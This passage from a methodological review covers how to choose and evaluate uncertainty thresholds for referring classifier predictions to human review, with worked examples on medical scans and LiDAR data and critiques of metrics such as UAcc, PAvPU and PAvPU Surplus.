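Yadav and colleagues chose a cut-off of 0.75 because MCC peaked there, at 0.881. MCC was almost as high at 0.70 (0.871) and 0.80 (0.875), so it gives little reason on its own to prefer one of these cut-offs. These figures probably don't measure error detection. At 0.75, sensitivity was 92.8% and specificity was 95.4%, which give an MCC of 0.88 only if positives and negatives are about equally common. The study's classifiers were wrong on only 2% to 3% of images, and at that error rate the same sensitivity and specificity would give an MCC of roughly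 0.5. When a paper reports a threshold that "maximises MCC", readers should check that the positives are the classifier's errors.

Weiss and Tonella (2021), in *Fail-Safe Execution of Deep Learning based Systems through Uncertainty Monitoring*, object to all rules of this kind for software that runs in the open world, because developers may know few of the errors that will occur in use and can't assume that the known ones are representative. They instead choose an acceptable false-alarm rate, ε. The developer collects the uncertainty scores of ordinary validation cases that the network classifies correctly, and sets the threshold so that only a share ε of these scores exceeds it. They used ε = 0.01 and 0.1, which fixes USpe on the validation data at 0.99 and 0.90.

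The drawback is that the rule doesn't control USen. On the 1,000 scans, a budget of 0.1 allows 95 false alarms, which puts the threshold between the two in the table and USen between 0.60 and 0.80. A hospital with a large set of labelled errors from its own patients has less reason to ignore them when choosing a threshold.

A target error rate on retained cases is easier to explain to clinicians. The evaluator picks the highest threshold that keeps the error rate among retained validation cases within the target. With a target of 1.5%, the original threshold for the scans passes, with 10 errors in 800 retained cases (1.25%), and the higher one fails, with 20 in 900 (2.2%). *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* offers a similar measure for image outlines, the highest coverage at which the accepted pixels have a Dice score above 0.82. The Dice score measures the overlap between a predicted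 and a reference outline, from 0 to 1.

A target needs a minimum coverage alongside it, because a system can meet the target by referring nearly every case. *SpatialUQ* also set thresholds on validation data so that the system would miss no more than 5% of diseased chest X-rays. Two of its networks met this target by referring 97.7% and 96.4% of all images. They missed only 0.93% and 1.22% of diseased cases, well below the 5% limit, but saved almost no work.

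The observed error rate is also only an estimate. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (Salem, Pontes and colleagues, 2026) replaces it with a Clopper–Pearson upper bound, an exact confidence limit for a proportion. For 10 errors in 800 retained scans, the observed rate is 1.25% and the 95% upper bound is about 2.1%, so these data don't support a claim that the error rate is at most 2%. To certify an error rate of 1% with 95% confidence, an evaluator needs at least 299 retained cases, even if it finds no errors among them.

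This bound holds for a threshold fixed in advance. Salem and colleagues pick the largest passing threshold from 100 candidates. They correct for the number of patient or question groups they test but not for the number of thresholds, so their stated confidence is probably somewhat too high.

### Setting the threshold from costs

None of these rules takes the cost of a mistake as an input. Suppose that acting on a wrong prediction costs c₁, that every review costs c₂, and that review corrects every error. If a prediction has a probability *q* of being wrong, acting on it has an expected cost of q × c₁, and reviewing it costs c₂. Review is cheaper when

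q > c₂ / c₁

An evaluator may instead charge c₂ only for unnecessary reviews, meaning reviews of correct predictions. The expected cost of review is then (1 − q) × c₂, and the condition becomes

q > c₂ / (c₁ + c₂)

If c₁ is 20 times c₂, the two cut-offs are 0.05 and 0.048, so the choice of formula hardly matters, but it matters a lot when the costs are similar. With equal costs, the first formula gives a cut-off of 1, so no review is ever worthwhile, while the second gives 0.5.

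As the previous section showed, maximising UAcc minimises FC + FU, so it is the second rule with FC and FU weighted equally. If *q* is known, this rule refers a case only when the prediction is more likely to be wrong than right, but most hospitals would ask for a second reading at a lower probability of error.

The totals for the 1,000 scans at a ratio of 20 to 1 are:

| Policy | FC | FU | TU | UAcc | Cost if every review counts | Cost if only unnecessary reviews count |
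|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refer nothing | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0.95 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Higher threshold | 20 | 70 | 30 | 0.91 | 500 | 470 |
| Original threshold | 10 | 160 | 40 | 0.83 | 400 | 360 |
| Refer everything | 0 | 950 | 50 | 0.05 | 1,000 | 950 |

The original threshold has the lowest penalty of the four policies under both ways of counting, although two of the others have a higher UAcc. The policy with the highest UAcc has a penalty at least two and a half times that of the original threshold.

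The formulas require a true probability of error. A well-calibrated classifier provides one directly, so at a 20-to-1 weighting the clinic would refer every prediction with a confidence below about 0.95. Alternatively, the clinic can compute 20 × FC + FU for each threshold on validation data and choose the threshold with the lowest total. This works for any score, calibrated or not.

The assumption that review corrects every error is optimistic. Asgharnezhad and colleagues cite findings that radiologists disagree with their colleagues 25% of the time and with themselves 20%. If review corrects only a share *s* of errors, it saves s × q × c₁ on average, and the first cut-off rises to c₂ / (s × c₁). With c₁ / c₂ = 20 and s = 0.8, the cut-off rises from 0.05 to 0.0625. *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification* (2026) avoids this assumption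 in its reporting by not counting a case sent to a radiologist as a correct classification or a confirmed detection.

A missed cancer is worse than a false alarm, so a single c₁ for both may be too crude. An evaluator can use a separate c₁, and therefore a separate threshold, for each predicted class. The values will still be rough, but clinicians can dispute a stated ratio of 20 to 1.

### Thresholds with a statistical guarantee

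A threshold that meets a target on validation data may miss it on the next patient simply because of sampling. Conformal risk control corrects for this. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, start with a trained model, *n* labelled calibration cases, and a loss for each case that never exceeds a maximum B and never increases as the rule becomes stricter. They choose the least strict setting λ that satisfies

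(n / (n + 1)) × (average loss at λ) + B / (n + 1) ≤ α

where α is the highest acceptable expected loss. To apply this to an uncertainty threshold, let the loss be 1 if a case is a false certainty and 0 otherwise. A lower threshold can turn a false certainty into a true uncertainty but never the reverse, so the loss can only fall. With N calibration cases, the rule becomes

(FC + 1) / (N + 1) ≤ α

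If the 1,000 scans are the calibration set and α is 0.01, the original threshold narrowly fails, since 11 / 1,001 is about 0.011. The evaluator has to lower it until no more than nine wrong predictions are still classed as certain. With fewer than 99 calibration cases, no threshold can pass at this α, even if none of the predictions classed as certain are wrong.

The extra 1 in the numerator counts the next patient as a false certainty, which is the worst case. If the share of false certainties among all N + 1 cases is still within α, it is within α whatever that patient's true outcome. When the cases are exchangeable, the new patient is equally likely to be any one of the N + 1, so the chance of a false certainty is no higher than this worst-case share.

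Everything else depends on exchangeability, which *NL2RCtrl* (2026) defines as the cases having the same joint distribution in any order. Independent draws from one population satisfy it. A new scanner or another hospital can break it, and so can a calibration set with many scans from each of a few patients. *ReCIRC* (2026) adds that the data used to fit the model must be independent of both the calibration and the test cases, so a developer can't reuse training images for calibration.

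The guarantee is also an average over both the calibration data and the test case, as *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains. A hospital with an unlucky calibration set can therefore exceed α. Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on polyp outlines, with 1,000 calibration images and a target of 0.1 for the average share of polyp pixels missed. Over 1,000 random splits, the mean was 0.0987 with a standard deviation of 0.0114. If those results were roughly normally distributed, about 45% of the splits exceeded 0.1, although some of the variation between splits comes from testing on only 781 images.

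Keeping the average error within budget also does not keep it within budget for every group of patients. Salem and colleagues found that a single threshold for all groups exceeded the error budget in up to 47% of trials after the mix of groups changed. Their experiments used language models on multiple-choice questions, but the same arithmetic applies when the groups are easy and difficult scans.

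The rule above limits false certainties as a share of all cases, which is different from the error rate on retained cases. A limit of 1% of all cases allows an error rate of 1.25% among retained cases at 80% coverage, and 10% at 10% coverage. Evaluators can't just substitute the retained error rate, because it need not fall as the threshold becomes stricter. If a lower threshold flags 100 more scans, all of them correctly classified, the rate rises from 10 in 800 to 10 in 700. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that their method can fail by an arbitrary amount for losses that both rise and fall as the threshold changes. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) extends the guarantees to such losses, but the guarantees then depend on how much the risk changes when one case enters or leaves the calibration set.

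### A risk tolerance set by clinicians

*Towards meaningful evaluation of uncertainty-aware segmentation workflows for medical applications* (Rimez, Lee and Barragan-Montero, 2026) applies the same kind of limit to tumour outlines in radiotherapy. Clinicians choose a quality floor Q, such as a Dice score of 0.7, and a risk tolerance R, such as 5%. The method then finds the threshold that accepts the most adequate outlines without review, while keeping the poor outlines accepted without review to at most R of all outlines. In terms of the four counts, it maximises TC / N subject to FC / N ≤ R. The resulting share of adequate, unreviewed outlines is the "automation gain".

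At a tolerance of 3% and a quality floor of 0.7, the better workflows for brain tumours had a gain above 50%. For pancreatic tumours, most workflows had a gain below the tolerance, so they might accept more bad outlines than good ones. Raising the floor to 0.8 cut the gain for brain tumours to 40% or less. The quality floor and the tolerance also affected which uncertainty method performed best, so a comparison at one setting may not hold at another.

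One of the paper's worked examples has a tolerance of 5% and a gain of 27%. Rimez and colleagues interpret this as less than 5% of *automated* outlines having a Dice score below 0.7. But their formula counts poor outlines as a share of all cases. If the system accepts good outlines in 27% of cases and poor ones in 5%, about 16% of the accepted outlines are poor. A clinician who agreed to a 5% tolerance could easily have meant 5% of accepted outlines.

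The method also lacks the conformal correction. Rimez and colleagues choose the threshold and estimate the gain on the same cases. They compute a lower confidence limit for the gain by bootstrapping (drawing repeated random samples from the data), but they keep the threshold fixed. Requiring (FC + 1) / (N + 1) ≤ R on separate calibration data would give the limit on poor outlines a formal basis, again only if the cases are exchangeable.

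### Choosing the threshold on the test set

The most common mistake in choosing a threshold is probably to try several values on the test set and report the best result. That result reflects how well the threshold fits those particular cases, and performance on new cases will usually be worse.

The problem is severe when a test set contains few errors. Suppose a method makes six errors, as two of the three methods in the COVID-19 study probably did. An evaluator who places the threshold just below the lowest-scoring error can report a USen of 1.0. But a seventh error is equally likely to hold any of the seven places in the ranking, so it has a one in seven chance of scoring below the other six. The expected USen on new data is therefore about 0.86.

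*Uncertainty-aware deep learning for trustworthy prediction of long-term outcome after endovascular thrombectomy* studies patients who had a blood clot removed after a stroke. It leaves the choice of threshold to physicians and reports performance at several values. A threshold of 0.6 flags 64 patients and gives an AUC of 0.92 on the rest. At 0.1, only 43 patients remain and the classifier is "flawless". Even if all 43 predictions were right, the 95% upper bound on the error rate would be 6.7%, without accounting for the choice among several thresholds. The figures fairly describe the trade-off in those patients, but they do not estimate how well the classifier would perform in a hospital that adopted a threshold of 0.1.

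*Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis* (Duan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a threshold set before external testing. The team's network outlines lesions on MRI scans, and they defined an outline as unreliable if its Dice score was below 0.80. They used 160 patients from one hospital for five-fold cross-validation, in which each fifth of the data serves once as validation data for a network trained on the rest. In each fold, they found the threshold for average entropy per patient that maximised Youden's index for detecting unreliable outlines. They took the median of the five thresholds, 0.52, and applied it unchanged to 50 patients from two other hospitals.

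The threshold flagged 84.3% of unreliable outlines (95% confidence interval 62.4% to 94.5%) and passed 79.6% of reliable ones. Of the outlines it passed, 89.5% were reliable. The study reports results for other thresholds from 0.40 to 0.60. Youden's index is 0.639 at the chosen threshold of 0.52 and peaks at 0.640 at 0.55, so choosing the threshold on the external patients would have barely improved the index.

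The study's figures are less reliable than its procedure. The published confidence intervals match flagging 16 of 19 unreliable outlines and passing 25 of 31 reliable ones. With 19 unreliable outlines, sensitivity can only change in steps of 5.3 percentage points, yet the study reports 85.6%, 84.3% and 81.9% at neighbouring thresholds. These values can't be simple proportions of the 50 patients, and the study doesn't explain how it calculated them.

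The score may also have changed between validation and testing. Each fold's threshold came from a single network with 30 dropout passes, but the external score came from all five networks together, with 150 passes. Averaging several networks tends to raise predictive entropy, because disagreement between them adds to it. Duan and colleagues also rescaled the entropy to run from 0 to 1 without saying how. If they used the lowest and highest values among the external patients, 0.52 corresponds to a different raw entropy in the external test than in validation, and the test data influenced the threshold. They warn against using the threshold with other scanners, MRI sequences or networks without recalibration.

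Youden's index is also a questionable choice for Duan and colleagues' purpose. They propose sending outlines below the threshold straight to automated measurement and surgical planning. With 19 unreliable and 31 reliable outlines, the index counts a missed unreliable outline as only 1.6 times as bad as an unnecessary review, and most surgeons would presumably put that ratio higher.

Each fold also had only about 32 validation patients, so the individual thresholds could vary considerably. The thyroid ultrasound study measured this kind of instability by setting aside part of each fold solely for choosing thresholds and recomputing them on 1,000 bootstrap samples. In a second analysis, it resampled the threshold-setting and test data together, so that the confidence intervals for the final results included the uncertainty in the threshold. It describes its predictive value goals (98% for ruling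 cancer out and 95% for ruling it in) as development targets that results on held-out data may not meet. *Cyst-X* (2025), which chose its thresholds for pancreatic cyst risk on validation data, gives a similar warning, particularly for small centres and patients who differ from those in the validation set.

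## Checking whether a high score means good uncertainty estimates

Some studies report only UAcc when summarising an uncertainty method. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Machine Learning-Based Pervasive Systems* (2025), which covers human activity recognition, takes a high value as a sign of strong alignment between a classifier and its uncertainty estimates. But a classifier with a base accuracy of 95% gets a UAcc of 0.95 even if the evaluator ignores the uncertainty scores and calls every prediction certain. Evaluators should compare any reported UAcc with this baseline.

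The same problem arises when evaluating diagnostic tests. In *Performance metrics in machine learning*, Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026) give the example of a condition present in 1% of cases. A rule that never predicts the condition has an accuracy of 0.990 but a balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) of only 0.500. In an uncertainty evaluation, the classifier's errors correspond to the condition, and its error rate corresponds to the prevalence.

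### UAcc and the never-flag baseline

UAcc is an average of USpe and USen, weighted by base accuracy and the error rate respectively (see the section on counting the outcomes). For the 1,000 scans, unflagged correct predictions contribute 0.79 and flagged errors contribute 0.04, giving a UAcc of 0.83. If the threshold missed all 50 errors and flagged the same correct predictions, UAcc would still be 0.79. With a classifier this accurate, UAcc depends almost entirely on USpe.

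Base accuracy is (TC + FU) / N, so subtracting it from UAcc leaves

UAcc − base accuracy = (TU − FU) / N

Flagging therefore gives a higher UAcc than never flagging only if more errors than correct predictions are flagged, that is, if UPre exceeds 0.5. The ensemble in the COVID-19 study by Asgharnezhad and colleagues probably flagged 5 errors and 28 correct predictions, which puts its UAcc 17.6 percentage points below the 95.4% it would have scored with no flags. The study also found that UAcc rose with the threshold and peaked at thresholds close to 1, so choosing the threshold with the highest UAcc would have left hardly any predictions flagged.

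The ensemble's flags were still better than random. Flagging at random gives a UPre equal to the error rate, here about 4.6%, and the ensemble's UPre was 15.1%, 3.3 times as high. *Towards Trustworthy AI for Glioma Diagnosis* (2026) also uses the error rate as the baseline for average precision, which summarizes UPre over many thresholds.

If the score is entropy or one minus the highest probability, a perfectly calibrated two-class classifier cannot be expected to have a UAcc above its base accuracy. Its predicted class always has a probability of at least 0.5, so any group of predictions that the threshold flags will contain, on average, at least as many correct ones as wrong ones. With three or more classes, the highest probability can fall below 0.5, and flagging can raise UAcc. For two classes, a UAcc above base accuracy points to miscalibration or chance, unless the score contains information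 that the averaged probabilities do not.

In *Enhancing Monte Carlo Dropout Performance for Uncertainty Quantification*, Asgharnezhad, Shamsi and colleagues (2025) nevertheless select the algorithm with the higher UAcc, because they expect it to give more reliable uncertainty estimates. They compare five versions of Monte Carlo dropout on a synthetic two-class dataset at three noise levels. UAcc is below base accuracy in all 15 results, so flagging no predictions would have given a higher UAcc every time. At the highest noise level, UAcc was 73.5% for ordinary dropout and 85.5% for a version with tuned settings, although both had a base accuracy of 92.5%.

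This gain of 12 points doesn't show that the tuned version flagged more errors. The published values all come in steps of half a percentage point, which suggests 200 test cases and therefore 15 errors for each version. Ordinary dropout could have flagged all 15 errors and 53 correct predictions, while the tuned version could have flagged no errors and 14 correct predictions. Those counts reproduce both UAcc values exactly, but USen would fall from 1 to 0. The opposite is just as possible, and only the four counts could show which happened.

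*Instance-Level Post Hoc Uncertainty Quantification in Object Detection* (2026) interprets the same ratio more cautiously. Like Mukhoti and Gal, it accepts that uncertain predictions can be correct, so it treats a high value as desirable but "not necessarily expected from a well-behaved uncertainty model". The paper also reports retained accuracy and USen.

### How the number of flags limits UAcc

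UAcc also has a ceiling that depends on how many predictions the threshold flags. The number of flagged predictions is TU + FU and the number of errors is TU + FC, so the difference between them is FU − FC. If a threshold flags 200 scans and the classifier made 50 errors, at least 150 of the flagged scans must be correct predictions. In general,

UAcc ≤ 1 − |share flagged − error rate|

For the 1,000 scans at the original threshold, the ceiling is 0.85 and the actual UAcc is 0.83. The COVID-19 ensemble flagged about 33 X-rays and made 6 errors, so it could have scored at most 79.4%. Its actual score of 77.8% is close to that ceiling. The score is low because the threshold flagged so many X-rays, not because it missed errors.

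A median threshold flags half the cases. For a base accuracy above 0.5, the ceiling becomes

UAcc ≤ 1.5 − base accuracy

A model with a base accuracy of 95% can't score above 0.55, even if every error has a higher uncertainty score than every correct prediction. Its lowest possible score is 0.45, and random flagging gives 0.50 on average. For a model with a base accuracy of 75%, the range is 0.25 to 0.75, so the weaker model with mediocre uncertainty estimates can score higher than the stronger model with perfect ones.

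Krishnakumar and Sreevalsan-Nair (2026) encountered this ceiling in *Role-Based Effectiveness of an Epistemic Uncertainty Estimate in Training Models*, where they trained networks to assign each point in LiDAR data to a class such as road, building or car. LiDAR uses laser pulses to record a street or landscape as millions of points. They compute PAvPU on patches of 30 neighbouring points and use the median patch uncertainty as the threshold. The uncertainty score measures how unusual the shape around a point is compared with the training data. They compute this score before training any network, so it is the same for all models, and differences in PAvPU depend only on where each model makes its errors.

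The table compares two of the study's small networks with PointNet++, a much stronger network for point data. The ceiling and USen can be calculated from the four patch shares reported in the study.

| Model and dataset | Accurate patches | PAvPU | Ceiling | USen | Inaccurate and certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network with weighted loss, Paris-Lille-3D | 40.8% | 0.70 | 0.91 | 0.67 | 19.5% |
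| PointNet++, Paris-Lille-3D | 95.2% | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.94 | 0.3% |
| Small network, Toronto-3D | 86.1% | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.71 | 4.0% |
| PointNet++, Toronto-3D | 93.3% | 0.49 | 0.57 | 0.42 | 3.9% |

On Paris-Lille-3D, PAvPU ranks the small network above PointNet++, which is the wrong order for anyone worried about silent failures. The small network is wrong on most patches, and a third of its wrong patches pass as certain. PointNet++ has few wrong patches, and the threshold flags 94% of them as uncertain. Krishnakumar and Sreevalsan-Nair acknowledge the ceiling and compare PAvPU only within a dataset. For highly accurate models, they recommend looking at the share of patches that are inaccurate and certain, FC / N, which a safety engineer would want to keep low.

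But FC / N also depends on base accuracy, because a model with few errors can't have many confident ones. In the two Toronto-3D rows, the shares are almost equal (4.0% and 3.9%), although the threshold flags 71% of the small network's errors and only 42% of PointNet++'s. Random flagging at the median would catch 50%, so PointNet++'s uncertainty score is slightly worse than chance at finding its errors on this dataset. Krishnakumar and Sreevalsan-Nair attribute PointNet++'s low PAvPU on this dataset to the median threshold too, but that threshold only limits PAvPU to 0.57, which can't explain a value below 0.50.

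### Comparing models of different accuracy

UAcc should therefore not be used to choose between models that differ in base accuracy, or between thresholds that flag different shares of cases. Readers need the base accuracy, which is also the never-flag baseline, and all four counts. They can then compute USen, USpe and the ceiling, and check how much of a difference in UAcc comes from the misclassified cases.

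USen and USpe are a better basis for comparison because neither depends directly on the error rate. Baygin and colleagues show that balanced accuracy and Youden's index do not depend directly on it either, but MCC does.

This comparison assumes that the two models' errors are equally hard to detect. A more accurate classifier may have eliminated the easy errors and kept the ones that look like correct predictions. Its USen could then be lower even though its uncertainty score is no less useful. Reporting FC / N as well helps, since a hospital may prefer a model that misses 5 of 10 errors to one that misses 10 of 50.

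### How many errors a test set needs

A rate computed from a few errors can be far from its true value. For a share *p* observed in *n* cases, the 95% Wilson interval is

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

For USen, *n* is the number of errors, not the number of test cases. The COVID-19 ensemble flagged 5 of 6 errors, which gives a Wilson interval from 0.44 to 0.97. The exact interval quoted earlier, 0.36 to 0.996, is wider because it guarantees at least 95% coverage, while the Wilson interval has about 95% coverage on average. Both intervals are so wide that the method could miss half of all errors or almost none.

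The ensemble's other rates are more certain. Its USpe, based on 125 correct predictions, has an interval from 0.70 to 0.84, and its UPre, 5 out of 33, has an interval from 0.07 to 0.31. The upper limit for UPre is well below 0.5, so the finding that never flagging gives a higher UAcc holds despite the small sample.

Tötsch and Hoffmann (2020), in *Classifier uncertainty*, derive a rule of thumb for planning a test. The width of a 95% interval is at most about 2/√n, so an interval of width *w* needs about 4/w² cases. A USen known to within 10 percentage points either way has a width of 0.2 and needs about 100 errors. Halving the width takes four times as many. The table shows what this means for a method that flags 80% of the errors in the test set:

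| Errors in the test set | Errors flagged | 95% Wilson interval for USen | Test cases needed at an error rate of 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 0.49 to 0.94 | 200 |
| 25 | 20 | 0.61 to 0.91 | 500 |
| 50 | 40 | 0.67 to 0.89 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 80 | 0.71 to 0.87 | 2,000 |
| 400 | 320 | 0.76 to 0.84 | 8,000 |

A more accurate classifier requires a larger test set to produce the same number of errors. At an error rate of 1%, it takes about 10,000 cases to get 100 errors. Cross-validation can produce more errors from a small dataset because every case serves as a test case once. In the COVID-19 study, testing on all 522 X-rays this way would have yielded about 24 errors instead of 6, but the result would describe several trained networks rather than one.

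Some studies with small test sets don't report this uncertainty. Tötsch and Hoffmann collected 24 classifiers from chemistry, biology and medicine, each tested on fewer than 500 cases, and found confidence intervals for only one. In one example, a method for estimating the purity of cocaine correctly classified 6 of 8 low-purity samples. The reported rate is 75%, but Tötsch and Hoffmann's 95% interval runs from 43% to 95%. They found the papers through an image search, so their sample doesn't show how common the omission is.

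These intervals also assume that the cases are independent, but slices from one patient's scan are not, and neighbouring LiDAR points are even more alike. Baygin and colleagues therefore call for resampling whole clusters, such as patients, when the data are grouped. They show that an accuracy of 0.70 across 10 participants has an interval from 0.35 to 0.93. A test set with 40 million points from one stretch of road can have a very narrow calculated interval and still be a poor guide to performance on another road.

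### Comparing two methods on the same cases

An evaluator can compare two uncertainty scores for the same classifier error by error, because the classifier's errors are the same for both. Suppose that score A flags 40 of 50 errors and score B flags 34. The 95% confidence intervals for the proportion of errors flagged, 0.67 to 0.89 for A and 0.54 to 0.79 for B, overlap, but the difference could still be statistically significant. McNemar's test uses only the errors that exactly one score flags and checks whether they divide evenly between A and B.

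| | Flagged by both | Only A | Only B | Neither | Exact p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario 1 | 34 | 6 | 0 | 10 | 0.03 |
| Scenario 2 | 32 | 8 | 2 | 8 | 0.11 |

The totals are 40 and 34 in both scenarios, but the evidence for A is stronger when B never catches an error that A misses. Readers cannot run this test if a paper publishes only the totals. The evaluator also has to compare the flagged correct predictions in the same way, or set both thresholds to flag the same number of cases. Otherwise A may catch more errors only because it flags more cases overall.

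When two methods differ in their predictions as well as their uncertainty estimates, as an ensemble and a dropout network do, they make different errors. The evaluator can then draw repeated bootstrap samples of patients, compute the metric for both methods on each sample, and use the spread of the differences to form a confidence interval for the difference. Scoring both methods on the same patients removes the variation that comes from some samples being harder than others.

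### One threshold for common and rare classes

A classifier usually sees fewer training examples of a rare class and assigns it higher uncertainty, so a single threshold can flag most of the rare class and little of the common one. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 scans show malignant tumours and the totals are the same as before:

| | Benign | Malignant | All scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, certain (TC) | 780 | 10 | 790 |
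| Correct, uncertain (FU) | 100 | 60 | 160 |
| Wrong, certain (FC) | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Wrong, uncertain (TU) | 11 | 29 | 40 |
| USen | 0.55 | 0.97 | 0.80 |
| USpe | 0.89 | 0.14 | 0.83 |
| UAcc | 0.88 | 0.39 | 0.83 |

The threshold flags 89% of malignant scans as uncertain but only 12% of benign ones. The system therefore rarely decides on a malignant scan without a radiologist, and it treats almost half of its false alarms as certain. The last column shows neither problem. A clinic might accept this because nearly every missed tumour goes to a radiologist, but it should know that the system is in effect a tool for clearing benign scans.

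The reverse can happen when a rare class resembles a common one. In the Toronto-3D data, road markings have the same shape as the surrounding road, and Krishnakumar and Sreevalsan-Nair had discarded the brightness measurements that distinguish the two. PointNet++ found almost none of the markings. Because the markings have an ordinary shape, their uncertainty scores are probably low, which may help explain this model's low USen. Markings make up about 2% of the test points, and patches that are both inaccurate and certain make up 3.9%.

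Evaluators should therefore publish the four counts for each class, with confidence intervals for the rates calculated from them. The benign USen above, 11 out of 20, has an interval from 0.34 to 0.74. If evaluators set a separate threshold for each class, the choice of threshold has to depend on the predicted class, because the true class is unknown when the system is in use.

### Objections to PAvPU and a proposed supplement

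Ma, Rai and colleagues (2024), in *Re-thinking Uncertainty Quantification Metrics for Semantic Segmentation*, raise three objections to PAvPU, the patch version of UAcc:

- PAvPU checks only whether the top class is right, while entropy depends on the probabilities of all classes. PAvPU is therefore not a proper scoring rule, meaning a score that a model optimises by stating its true probabilities.
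- Uncertainty varies widely between classes, so one threshold mostly separates common classes from rare ones. Patches of a rare class, such as pedestrians, tend to count as uncertain, and an uncertain patch adds to PAvPU only if it is wrong.
- Random uncertainty scores also produce patches that are accurate and certain, and how many depends on the model's accuracy. PAvPU values for models of different accuracy are therefore not comparable.

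Their remedy for the last objection is PAvPU Surplus. It measures how much more accurate certain patches are than patches in general, weights this by the share of certain patches, divides by the standard deviation of accuracy, and adds the matching term for wrong and uncertain patches. The result simplifies to

Surplus = 2 × √(coverage × (1 − coverage)) × φ

where φ is the correlation between being accurate and being certain. For a two-by-two table φ is the same as MCC. At the original threshold for the 1,000 scans, coverage is 0.80 and φ is 0.34, so the Surplus is 0.28.

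Surplus does remove agreement by chance. It averages 0 when cases are flagged at random, and it approaches 0 as the share of flagged cases approaches 0, so never flagging no longer earns a high score. Ma and colleagues illustrate the benefit on Cityscapes with patches that straddle the edge between objects. One network has a PAvPU of 0.847 on these patches but a Surplus of −0.004. A PAvPU that high can arise without any link between accuracy and uncertainty, for example if about 92% of the patches were wrong and, independently, about 92% were uncertain. Ma and colleagues interpret a negative Surplus as a sign that the uncertainty is meaningless, but values this close to zero are unstable. For another network, Surplus on edge patches changed from −0.008 to 0.034 and then 0.073 as the patch width grew from 3 to 5 and 7 pixels.

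Surplus does not make models of different accuracy comparable. At a median threshold, coverage is 0.5 and Surplus equals φ. With an error rate *e* below one half, its value is

Surplus = (2 × USen − 1) × √(e / (1 − e))

A model with 95% accurate patches can reach a Surplus of at most 0.23, even if the threshold flags every error. A model with 75% accurate patches reaches 0.25 when the threshold flags only 72% of its errors. The same reversal appears in real data when Surplus is computed from the four shares in the LiDAR study. On Paris-Lille-3D, Surplus is 0.41 for the weak network and 0.20 for PointNet++, which is the same ranking as PAvPU gives. Youden's index ranks PointNet++ higher, at 0.47 against 0.42. But the problem does show up in Surplus on Toronto-3D, where PointNet++ scores −0.04.

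The problem arises partly because Ma and colleagues justify dividing by the standard deviation with a mistaken claim, that the standard deviation of accuracy grows as the task gets easier. For a patch that is either accurate or not, the standard deviation is √(a(1 − a)), where *a* is the share of accurate patches. This is largest at *a* = 0.5 and falls to 0.22 at *a* = 0.95. Dividing by it raises the scores of accurate models, but not by enough to cancel the ceiling.

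Ma and colleagues' comparison of eight networks also does not show that Surplus is independent of accuracy. They measure accuracy by mean intersection over union, the average overlap between predicted and true regions. The three networks with the highest overlap have the three lowest Surplus values, and the network with the lowest overlap has the highest Surplus. They conclude that smaller models tend to have better uncertainty estimates and larger ones better accuracy. The same pattern would appear if the maximum possible Surplus fell as accuracy rose. However, overlap is not the same as patch accuracy, and they do not publish the counts needed to tell the two explanations apart.

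Surplus still counts only the top class, so it doesn't resolve the objection about the remaining probabilities. That objection matters to someone who wants to grade the whole distribution, for which proper scores such as the Brier score exist, but it matters less for referral, where the system acts on the top class alone. The objection about rare classes is well founded, and Ma and colleagues address it by reporting results per class. For one network, Surplus was 0.28 overall but ranged from 0.08 to 0.46 across single-class patches.

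### Why thresholded metrics are still useful

The four counts are still useful. A deployed system runs at one threshold at a time, and the counts at that threshold describe what its users will experience, such as how many scans a radiologist has to reread and how many errors nobody catches. Threshold-free measures average over settings that no clinic would use and cannot supply those numbers on their own. Krishnakumar and Sreevalsan-Nair defend PAvPU on similar grounds. Its four categories distinguish a model that gives no warning of its errors from one that does, which a single rank correlation cannot do.

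This defence applies only when the evaluation uses the same threshold as the system will use in practice. A median threshold rarely meets this condition, because it flags half of the scans for rereading, and few hospitals would install a classifier that required so much review.

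## Reporting performance over all thresholds

The four counts describe a classifier at one threshold. Evaluators comparing uncertainty methods often have no threshold yet, because the right one depends on where the classifier will be used. They can instead vary the threshold over its whole range, recount at each step and plot the results as a curve. The area under the curve summarises performance over all thresholds in one number.

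### Three curves from eight predictions

Suppose classifier E makes eight predictions, ranked here from the least to the most uncertain:

| Rank | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty score | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| Prediction | Correct | Wrong | Correct | Correct | Correct | Correct | Wrong | Wrong |

A threshold of 0.45 or more flags nothing. Lowering it flags one more prediction at a time, starting with rank 8:

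| Flagged | TC, FU, FC, TU | USen | 1 − USpe | UPre | Coverage | Retained error | FC / N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5, 0, 3, 0 | 0 | 0 | – | 1 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| 1 | 5, 0, 2, 1 | 0.33 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.875 | 0.286 | 0.250 |
| 2 | 5, 0, 1, 2 | 0.67 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.750 | 0.167 | 0.125 |
| 3 | 4, 1, 1, 2 | 0.67 | 0.2 | 0.67 | 0.625 | 0.200 | 0.125 |
| 4 | 3, 2, 1, 2 | 0.67 | 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.125 |
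| 5 | 2, 3, 1, 2 | 0.67 | 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.375 | 0.333 | 0.125 |
| 6 | 1, 4, 1, 2 | 0.67 | 0.8 | 0.33 | 0.250 | 0.500 | 0.125 |
| 7 | 1, 4, 0, 3 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.43 | 0.125 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | 0, 5, 0, 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.375 | 0 | – | 0 |

The error-detection ROC curve plots USen against 1 − USpe. For classifier E, USen rises to 0.67 with no false alarms, then stays there until the threshold has flagged four of the five correct predictions, because the error at rank 2 has a lower score than all four.

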